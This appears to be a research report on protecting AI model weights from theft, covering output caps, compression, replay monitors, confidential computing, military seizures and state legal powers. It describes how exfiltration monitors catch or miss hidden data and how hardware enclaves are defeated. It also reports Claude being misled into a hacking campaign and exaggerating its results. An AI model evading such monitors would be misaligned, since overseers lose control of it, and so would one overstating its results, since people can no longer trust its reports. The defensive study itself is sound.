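Developers could lower the cap by compressing their models' answers before they leave the protected servers. A language model compresses text well because it can often predict the next token, and a predictable token takes few bits to record. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, cut chatbot answers to about 18 percent of their size with an ordinary open model and to 9 percent with small add-ons trained on particular kinds of text. By the post's arithmetic, the first reduction extends the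 one day to five and the second extends it to ten. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible shrinks them to 3 or 4 percent, but the customer receives a different text.

The researchers also tested a more extreme method. A small model outside the protected servers drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model inside sends back the answers as ten bits. The method isn't reliable, but if it were, the cap could be low enough to hold a thief back for 250 days. On problems that the small model got wrong and the large one got right, the ten bits corrected 23 percent of the answers in a school mathematics test and 8 percent in Humanity's Last Exam. When the small model answered its own questions, it corrected 19 and 6.5 percent, so most of the gain came from checking its own work.

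A thief can also compress a model's weights. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) pointed out that ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to serve customers, but a thief doesn't need that speed. A thief can also accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. They tested this on two small open models, originally stored at 16 bits per weight, and measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

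| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at a compression that the paper rounds up to sixteenfold. The larger model lost 22 points at a milder compression, but it got a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the loss. Brown and colleagues suggest that bigger models are easier to compress and that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold. They base that figure on how closely the compressed weights match the originals. Nobody ran the compressed model through a full set of tests, so the figure is worrying but unconfirmed.

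These ratios are also relative to 16 bits per weight. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 at four bits per weight, so going down to 1.15 would make that file only 3.5 times smaller. For a developer that stores its models this compactly, the tenfold compression in the opening example probably overestimates how much a thief could shrink the weights, on current evidence.

Both kinds of compression fit into one formula. Let U be the text a developer sends each day and r the number of times smaller it can make that text. A thief who takes the entire allowance needs

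T = (M / U) × (r / k)

days. If M and U are equal and the developer compresses text tenfold, a thief who can't compress the weights needs ten days, and one who can shrink them 3.5-fold needs about three. Greenblatt's proposal relied on text being easier to compress than weights. That still seems true of four-bit files, but Brown and colleagues' results make it doubtful for 16-bit ones.

Brown and colleagues also modelled the theft of a 3.6-terabyte model by someone who has to hide the data in ordinary-looking answers. Under their assumptions for a text-only service, the thief can extract at most about 600 megabytes a day, so the full file would take 6,000 days, or 188 days after 32-fold compression. If the chance of detection is 0.1 percent per day, as they assume, compression raises the thief's chance of success from 0.25 percent to 83 percent. But the detection rate is a guess, and at 1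 percent per day the chance of success with compression drops to 15 percent. Better monitoring could therefore undo most of the thief's gain from compression in this kind of theft.

The type of service also matters. A user who receives one image a day gets about 50 times as much data as one who receives only text, and stealing the compressed weights would then take less than four days. Developers can avoid much of this risk by keeping the language model on separate servers from systems that produce images, sound and video. The limit also has to cover the whole data centre, since a thief who controls thousands of servers could take a small piece from each.

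Attempts to protect the weights file have had mixed results. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Researchers also tried constantly rearranging the weights so that pieces copied at different times wouldn't fit together, but this failed because they found a way to realign the pieces. A hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made worked better. It survived further training, although nobody tested it against a deliberate attempt to remove it. A watermark helps only if someone finds the stolen copy, and an intelligence service would have little reason to let that happen.

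### Checking the answers

A developer can also check whether answers carry hidden data. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens. If the developer fixes those numbers in advance, a second, trusted server can replay the request and should get almost the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such checks would limit the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. For a 1-terabyte model with a terabyte of daily traffic, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

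That estimate depends on how many false alarms the developer can tolerate. The paper puts the rate below 1 percent in its abstract and at 0.01 percent in its introduction, or fewer than 10,000 versus 100 false alarms per million checks. Two honest servers sometimes produce different tokens because small rounding differences in the chips can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed in honest replays, and 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one difference.

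Their monitor therefore collects weak evidence over many answers. It keeps a running score that begins at 1, and after each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a difference that rounding can't easily explain and 0 otherwise. q is the highest rate at which honest servers plausibly produce such answers, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With q at 0.1 and λ at 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean one halves it. An honest server's score doesn't tend to grow, because the average multiplier is at most 1, but four suspicious answers in a row take it above 900. The real monitor averages seven such scores and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 percent chance of ever setting it off, provided the traffic stays like that used for calibration.

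In tests on four open models, the monitor always caught an attacker who didn't know the fixed random numbers, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the numbers was harder to catch. On one model the monitor found every leak by such an attacker at the two higher rates tested, but on another it found none at any of the rates tested. The two models on which it performed worst were mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many of the largest models share this design, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

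They also tried the 2025 detector as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. It flagged at least 98 percent of the honest test runs and missed the less informed attacker completely. This comparison is a little unfair to the older work, which did not specify how to combine its warnings over time. But the result suggests that the 200 days is not protection a developer could switch on today.

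Leaks that escaped the new monitor carried only about 0.03 bits per token. At an output of a terabyte of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens, less than 2 gigabytes a day would get out even if every answer carried hidden data, and stealing a 1-terabyte model would take over 500 days. This is a strong result for protecting weights, but small secrets such as passwords and signing keys would still get through.

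### Keeping the weights encrypted while in use

Caps and monitors limit what leaves a compromised server. Confidential computing is meant to stop an intruder on the server from reading the weights, by keeping them readable only inside a protected area of the chips. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. The developer checks the signature and the software, and sends the decryption key only if both are correct.

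Nvidia's H100 chips implemented this scheme only partly. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), they encrypted data travelling to and from the main processor but not the chip's own memory or the direct links between chips. The next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for both. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown by running the same work with the protection on and off on a server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost 1 to 3 percent of their speed when answering users and 10 to 13 percent in training. Badly configured ones lost 30 to 40 percent.

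Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from reporting a small slowdown, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test. If the results hold, speed is no longer a good reason to serve models without this protection. They did not test whether the protection works, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security review of the H100 scheme, found that Nvidia discloses too little for outsiders to judge how well the scheme would withstand attacks.

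TEE.fail, the cheap attack of October 2025, defeats the latest protections in Intel, AMD and Nvidia processors, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker has to place a small device next to a memory chip and control the operating system, and the attack then takes about three minutes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted pattern, so someone watching the memory can recognise repetitions. Fixing this would require new hardware, and waiting for that is unrealistic, according to the paper.

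AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its product does not promise to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. In September 2026 another group presented DDRop, an attack that also combines control of the server with added hardware and works against both companies' products (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

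Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can also defeat attestation by diverting a connection to a compromised machine after the customer has verified a genuine one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tried seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

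Confidential computing is still worth having because it removes the easiest route for a remote hacker or administrator. It offers much less protection against a bribed technician, a state that secretly tampers with servers on their way to the data centre, or anyone who controls the building. It also doesn't help if the software inside the protected area is flawed, since attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe.

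### What AI adds to a state's hackers

AI can speed up the earlier part of a theft, when the intruder is still trying to reach the weights. The best-known case is the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. The operators chose targets including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data.

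Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that would let others check the account or look for the same intruders.

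If the estimate is right, AI mostly saves attackers labour. A team that hands 80 to 90 percent of its work to AI could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, although supervising the AI and correcting its mistakes would reduce that gain. A group of ten might then attempt the kind of hacking that RAND assumes takes a hundred people in its OC4 class. The group would still lack an OC4 attacker's other resources, such as recruited agents.

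The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, reported in December 2025 that leading models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks. The institute also ran the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

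No defenders watched the simulated network, and nothing penalised the model for setting off alarms. The test is therefore weak evidence of how Mythos Preview would do against a laboratory with a good security team. But Anthropic has since released a successor, so the April scores probably understate what the best models could do by the end of the year.

### Senator Warner's statement

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of AI models before release. The Economist repeated the quotation, and social media users soon presented it as news that an AI had hacked the NSA.

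Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the statement referred to an internal exercise in which the government used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, later said that it would be "a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

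The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports a more modest version from an unnamed official. The official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the tests and that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours, but added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

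Finding a flaw is only one step of a break-in, so the official's account differs greatly from Warner's. Warner's words were reported second-hand, the official spoke anonymously, and nobody has published the test's results. It is also unclear what access Mythos had at the start. If it began inside a classified network, it did not have to get past the barrier that would give a foreign attacker the most trouble. The official's account is probably safer to rely on. Even so, an AI that finds flaws in well-guarded government systems within hours could probably find some in an AI laboratory's systems.

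### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them of recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not describe the discoveries and said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, however, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

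Some coverage claimed much more than the agencies had. Tangermann's (2026) article doesn't support its own headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. Tangermann notes that no company has publicly announced such a breakthrough. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

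The risk to model weights depends on which systems the discoveries affect. The quantum-resistant standards mainly replace public-key methods, which computers use to agree on secret keys and to prove their identity. Stored files are normally encrypted with a different kind of method. If the discoveries concern public-key systems, the more likely danger to a laboratory is an attacker who forges a login or a software update, or who reads weights recorded as they moved between data centres. Old recordings of weights would be worth less than old recordings of diplomatic messages, because a model decrypted five years late will have been surpassed many times.

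### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Some people expect attackers to gain more from AI than defenders, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. Fixing a flaw is also slower than finding one, since someone has to confirm that it is real, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade every user to install it. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Maintainers had had little time to act by then, but the figure shows that flaws accumulate while they wait to be fixed.

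The case for defenders is that they can search their own source code before releasing it, and that one repair protects every user. AI can also write repairs. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in August 2025, automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software, and repaired 11 of them. The average cost was about $150 per task. The competition counted a repair once it passed the tests, but in practice a repair protects users only once they install it.

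Early access also favours defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations so that they could find flaws in their systems before others did, but CISA was not among them at first, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA got the model and used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's software. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* notes that it is unclear whether the government also used it for attacks.

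The head start may also be short. In June 2026, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the Trump administration that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Many of the signatories already used other models, including open ones that any state can download. If they are right, withholding the best model gives defenders a head start of some months at most.

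Over several years, defenders may well gain the advantage, because each repair also removes some of the zero-days that states have stockpiled. The next year or two look worse, since AI finds flaws faster than organisations can install the fixes. AI laboratories are in a better position than most. They have the strongest models before anyone else, write much of their own software and can update it within hours, but they also depend on chips, network equipment and cloud services that other companies have to fix. While that backlog lasts, a laboratory has to assume that a state will sometimes get in. This makes a strict cap on outgoing data more valuable, because the cap still works after an intruder has got past every other defence.

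## The record of armed seizures of data centres and strategic plants

Soldiers who occupy a data centre can physically remove the weights, so caps on outgoing data don't slow them as they would a hidden intruder. There is no public record of an army doing this to get an AI model. The evidence comes from seizures of ordinary data centres, nuclear sites and military equipment, and from air strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

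According to RAND, only states and exceptionally large criminal organisations could attempt a military takeover, and they are deterred by the cost and likely retaliation rather than the difficulty of the assault. Once inside, soldiers can get through barriers and do complicated work that burglars would not have time for. RAND lists armed break-ins separately. These need only a small team, which may drug or overpower the guards and still hope to go unnoticed. RAND's example is a Chicago data centre that was broken into four times in two years.

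RAND's two precedents for a takeover come from Myanmar and Ukraine. The other six cases below differ in who held the surrounding territory and what the attackers wanted.

| Case | Who held the area | Apparent aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruneval radar station, France, 1942 | Germany | Learn how a new German radar worked | British raiders took its main parts and an operator |
| German nuclear programme, 1945 | Advancing Allied armies | Get the scientists and uranium before others did | Most leading scientists, uranium, heavy water and papers |
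| USS Pueblo, 1968 | Nobody; at sea off North Korea | Capture an American intelligence ship | The ship, cipher machines and many documents |
| Communications sites in Crimea, 2014 | Russian forces, increasingly | Isolate the peninsula | Lost phone and internet links |
| Data centres in Myanmar, 2021 | Myanmar's own army | Cut communications during a coup | An internet shutdown |
| Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Ukraine, 2022 | Russia's invading army | Control the plant and its electricity | The plant, but no lasting supply of electricity |
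| Missile plant near Masyaf, Syria, 2024 | Syria | Stop production | Israeli raiders took documents and destroyed the plant |
| Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026 | The UAE and Bahrain | Damage facilities linked to the US | Outages and lost data, but no capture |

### Sites taken during coups and invasions

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government on 1 February 2021. That day, according to RAND, soldiers broke into data centres nationwide and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. The New York Times reported later that month that the soldiers had brought wire cutters as well as rifles. They ordered technicians to switch off the internet, and they cut some cables without knowing what they were cutting.

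The army was operating in its own country and largely achieved the blackout it wanted while it arrested politicians. This is good evidence that soldiers can get into data centres and that technicians will often cooperate at gunpoint. But finding and copying a particular file is much harder than switching machines off, so the case is weak evidence that an army could do it.

The seizures in Crimea had a similar purpose. Russia had thousands of troops at its naval base there when soldiers without insignia occupied the regional parliament on 27 February 2014. The next day the telecoms operator Ukrtelecom reported that unknown people had seized several of its communications hubs and damaged cables, cutting phone and internet service across much of the peninsula. A few days later the head of Ukraine's security service said that equipment installed at Ukrtelecom's premises was blocking the phones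 of members of parliament. Because Russia kept control of Crimea, it could repair the network afterwards, and within months a Russian state company had laid a new cable to the peninsula.

RAND does not name the Ukrainian nuclear plant, but it presumably means Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest, which Russian troops attacked and occupied on the night of 3 March 2022. The plant had supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity. Ukrainian operators kept working under Russian guard, but fighting repeatedly cut the power lines, and the last of the six reactors stopped supplying the grid that September. The plant then stayed shut for at least three years, so neither Ukraine nor Russia could use its electricity, and its staff fell by more than half.

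An occupier who wanted a data centre's computing power would have similar trouble, but one who wanted only the weights would need electricity, cooling and staff for a few hours at most. Russian troops also held the disused Chernobyl plant for five weeks in 2022. Ukrainian officials later said the soldiers had looted or destroyed nearly 700 computers there, so even troops who came for other reasons may take the equipment.

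The Allied search for Germany's nuclear programme is probably the closest precedent for what a competent occupier of an AI laboratory would do. The Alsos Mission, an American unit that included physicists, travelled with the advancing armies and sometimes ahead of them. In April 1945 it hurried into south-west Germany before French troops could arrive and dismantled an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. German scientists had buried the uranium in a field and sunk their papers in a cesspool, but they gave up both under questioning. Another Allied team removed about 1,100 tonnes of uranium ore from a plant at Stassfurt. The British then held ten of the scientists in an English country house for six months and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones.

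The mission knew what to look for, and it took the scientists as well as the material. It learned little physics, because the German programme was years behind the American one. The main gain was keeping the scientists and their uranium from France and the Soviet Union.

### Raids and a captured ship

In these four cases an army already controlled the surrounding territory or was about to. A foreign state that wanted a model from a laboratory deep inside a rival's country would have to get in and out again, which is much harder but not impossible. At Bruneval, about 120 British paratroopers brought a radar mechanic, removed the parts they needed and left by boat the same night. At Masyaf, according to the Israeli army, about 120 commandos flew in by helicopter and were gone in under three hours.

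North Korea captured the Pueblo without a wider war. As its patrol boats closed in, the crew tried to burn, shred and smash the secret material on board, but there was too much of it and most survived. The cipher machines were of limited use without the secret keys, which the US Navy changed regularly. But John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had recently begun selling such keys to the Soviet Union, and Soviet experts reportedly examined the captured machines. Keeping the keys somewhere else therefore does not protect a system if the attacker also has an insider there.

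These attackers faced less retaliation than RAND's warning would suggest. Britain and Germany were already at war, and Syria was too weak to retaliate. The United States, occupied with the war in Vietnam, recovered the Pueblo's crew after eleven months by signing an apology, which its negotiator disowned aloud beforehand. North Korea still has the ship. These cases don't suggest that the United States would respond as mildly to foreign soldiers landing in Memphis, where the largest known AI data centre stands. The risk to the attacker depends heavily on where the data centre is, and one in a small allied country is a less dangerous target than one in Tennessee.

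### Destruction without capture

A state that only wants to keep something from a rival can destroy a site instead of occupying it. In March 1945 more than 600 American bombers destroyed a uranium-processing plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, because Soviet troops would reach it first. But Soviet scientists later found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide stored elsewhere in Germany.

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are the clearest modern case of a military attack on data centres. On 1 March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, drones "directly struck" two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one landed near a third in Bahrain, according to the AWS statement reported by Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute, a data centre research body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size,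 according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

It is less clear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Both accounts could be true if the drone missed or was shot down. Drones hit Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in April, so an accident is a poor explanation for the campaign as a whole.

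AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones" so that a failure in one should not affect the others. The March strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline. According to AWS's notice in 404 Media, the fire brigade at one site shut off the outside power and the generators while it fought the fire, and water used against the fires did further damage. In July Iran claimed a cruise-missile strike on Amazon's main site in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). If the claim is true, some of the damage there happened after March.

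In September AWS gave up on recovering some of its customers' data. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline and that data kept only in one of the UAE zones could not be recovered. AWS admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). Most customers were working again from other regions, using backups or data they could still copy out.

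Iran got no data from the strikes. A developer with copies of its model on another continent would have lost chips and had its service to customers interrupted, but it would have kept the weights. The strikes have a slight connection to a frontier model, since the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work. About a month after the first strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia among its possible targets in the Gulf, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

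The eight cases show that states will attack data centres and strategic plants when they see enough reason to, and that getting into a site is often easier than getting what the attackers wanted from it. They cannot provide a probability of attack, because nobody has counted the sites that armies considered attacking and left alone. None of the eight involved a frontier laboratory or a large file that the attackers needed to read.

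### What soldiers inside a data centre would hold

How much an occupier gains depends on the form in which the weights exist in the building, and on who can unlock them.

| Where the weights are | What the soldiers hold | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted drives, key at another site | An unreadable file | The key |
| Encrypted drives, key in a protected device on site | The file and a locked box with its key | Hardware specialists, or someone who can authorise the key's release |
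| Memory of an ordinary running server | A readable copy | An administrator's login and perhaps an hour |
| Memory of a running server with confidential computing | A model they may be able to use but not copy | A physical attack on the processors, or a software flaw |
| An unencrypted backup or laptop | A readable copy | Only the means to run it |

Laboratories can encrypt stored weights with a key too long for any computer to guess. Soldiers who carry off every drive in the building then can't read the weights without the key. The weights are less secure if the key is in the same building. RAND describes how attackers get into tamper-resistant hardware by drilling, probing, freezing, dissolving the casing in acid or feeding the device irregular clock signals. It considers this difficult but within the reach of skilled state actors. An occupier can take the device home and work on it for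 months, although some devices erase their keys when they detect tampering.

A running server is much more valuable to seize than one that is switched off, because in practice AI chips have to decrypt the weights before they can compute with them. A single server that is answering queries can therefore hold a complete, readable copy in its memory. Someone with an administrator's login could copy a 2-terabyte model to portable drives in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, while a covert thief limited by an upload cap might need months.

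Confidential computing is meant to prevent that copy, but it is weakest against an attacker who controls the building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that commercial AI chip makers do not promise to withstand physical attacks. It adds that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, which the TEE.fail attack targets. An occupier with the right specialists and a few undisturbed days would have a fair chance of defeating these protections.

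Soldiers who seized a data centre might not need to copy anything at first. They could use the model on the servers there, even if the building's internet connection were cut, but only as long as they held the site and the servers kept running.

Memory loses its contents soon after the power goes, so a shutdown leaves the occupier with only the encrypted drives. Data centres have batteries and generators that keep the machines running when the outside supply is cut, so somebody has to switch those off too, as the fire brigade did in the UAE. RAND mentions that attackers could get around a shutdown by freezing memory chips with liquid nitrogen and reading what remains. This would be very unlikely to recover terabytes of weights from AI chips, whose memory is sealed inside the same package as the processor. But it might recover a short key from a server's ordinary memory, and that key would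 unlock the drives.

Threatening the staff may be quicker than any of this. The *SL5 Standard* requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected models, and two people to approve critical operations. These rules work well against a single bribed engineer, but soldiers can capture both people, so the second approval adds no protection unless it has to come from someone at another site.

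Attackers can also avoid all these obstacles by taking a less protected copy of the weights. During a long training run, developers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that let them resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation calls a checkpoint a "portable copy of the model" and finds that existing security standards do not cover checkpoints well enough. Weights on researchers' laptops are also less protected, although the speaker in *Security* expects such copies to become rarer.

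An attacker who occupies a site therefore gets a usable model only if the soldiers find an unencrypted copy, keep a server running long enough to read its memory, or capture people who can release the key. If the servers are off and the keys are out of reach, the attacker gets only chips and drives. The owner still loses the use of the site, and also loses the model if there was no copy elsewhere.

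### Defences against soldiers

Private guards can stop burglars and may stop a small armed team, but they cannot be expected to defeat an army. Under American law, even nuclear power plant operators, who must employ armed guards, do not have to design their plants to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. Defending against such an attack is the government's job. It would be odd to require more of a company that runs a data centre. In an assault, the guards' most useful task is probably to delay the soldiers while others shut the machines down.

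Measures against a military takeover would belong at RAND's SL5. RAND assigned each measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the attack it addresses. It counted any score above 1 as feasible, and military takeover scores above 1 only for OC5. But the physical protection at SL5 follows American rules for top-secret material, which are mainly meant to keep out spies. SL5 also covers only *most* OC5 operations, so a site could meet the definition and still fall to an army.

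The *SL5 Standard* is meant to address physical intrusion, among other attacks, and bases its building rules on those for American intelligence facilities. These rules cover fences, interlocking doors and motion sensors. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open and within 15 if it is locked away. The copy would take 33 minutes, so a 5-minute response could stop a small raid, but not a force large enough to hold off the guards.

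Destroying encryption keys works better than destroying equipment. The Pueblo's crew had to destroy paper and metal by hand, but a laboratory can make terabytes of stored weights unreadable by erasing a key of a few dozen bytes. The *SL5 Standard* says that chips which detect tampering may respond by erasing sensitive data. If another copy of the key exists at a safe site, a false alarm only interrupts service for some hours, so the laboratory can set the trigger to react early. The system also has to switch off the servers, because erasing the stored key does not remove weights already in memory.

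The laboratory can also divide the key so that no single site has enough of it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number s, and the laboratory picks two random numbers a and b to make the formula

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

It gives each of five people one value, from f(1) to f(5), with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Any three values are enough to work out the key s, but any two fit every possible key equally well. If no site has more than two of the five people, soldiers who capture one site can't learn anything about the key, even by threatening the people there.

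This arrangement is awkward for servers that must restart unattended at night. They need a remote computer to send the key automatically, and that computer might keep sending keys to genuine machines after soldiers have taken the building. To prevent this, the remote computer could require a regular all-clear signal from the site and stop sending keys when the signal fails. Staff would also need a way to stop the signal without the soldiers noticing.

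RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that only run finished models and are secured to SL5. It recommends them for national security and emergency services. According to the paper, they could be built now with proven technology, but they would need fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. The design is meant to prevent theft, but it might also help against an occupation, because threatening the staff achieves much less if they have no means of exporting the weights.

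Keeping copies of a model at several sites protects the owner's use of it but gives attackers more places to capture it. If each of n sites has an independent chance s of falling, the attacker takes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, and the owner loses all of them with probability sⁿ. With four sites and a 5 percent chance for each, these probabilities are about 19 percent and 1 in 160,000. The real chance of losing all four is much higher if they are in the same war zone, as Amazon found when the strikes damaged several of its zones at once. Backups on another continent are safer, and an encrypted backup with its key stored elsewhere adds little risk of capture. The *SL5 Standard* limits the damage by keeping each isolated group of machines with access to the weights in one building and forbidding network links between such groups, so soldiers who take one building have no direct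 connection to the next.

The choice of country probably matters more than any security measure at the site itself. The first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE, built with OpenAI and other American companies, stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The troops make a ground assault much less likely, but Iran targeted the base during the war and in April threatened the AI site in a video with a map. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carries a Reuters report that officials now expect to spread the campus across the country, put some of it underground and add air defences. They are also considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

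These changes are mostly meant to protect against drones and missiles. A buried data centre with few entrances would also be easier to defend against foreign raiders, but no harder for the host country's own army to enter, since that army is already in the country and may have legal authority to go in.

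## How a home or host government could take control of a laboratory

RAND mostly assumes the thief is foreign, but warns that companies will have a "significantly harder time" securing their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. A foreign thief has to get past guards, encryption and monitoring, whereas the home government can order the company to remove these protections and prosecute employees who refuse. Dividing an encryption key among five people protects it from soldiers who capture one building, but a court can order all five to hand over their parts if they live in the same country.

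How much a government can lawfully demand varies by country. American law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies.

### What American law allows

Congress has never passed a law about seizing AI models, so a president who wanted one would have to rely on older powers.

| Legal route | What it allows | What governments have used it for | Does it reach weights? |
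|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | Making a company accept government orders and fill them first | Routine military supplies; ventilators in 2020 | Possibly access to a model; no court has ruled on a demand for weights |
| Defense Production Act, information powers | Demanding reports and records | Reports on large AI training runs, 2023–25 | Only information about them |
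| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | Taking over a plant that refuses certain military orders | Similar laws supported seizures in the 1940s | Perhaps, along with the building |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | Closing or controlling communications facilities in war or emergency | Radio stations in the Second World War | Network links perhaps; data centres are doubtful |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Sanctions | It could stop a transfer abroad but hardly a seizure at home |
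| Procurement law | Refusing to buy from a supplier, or excluding it as a security risk | Anthropic, 2026 | No, but it puts pressure on the company |

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. The Pentagon places some 300,000 priority orders under it each year, mostly for ordinary parts and materials. A company that wilfully disobeys one can be fined up to $10,000, and its managers can be imprisoned for up to a year. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act's information powers to make developers of the largest models report who held the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

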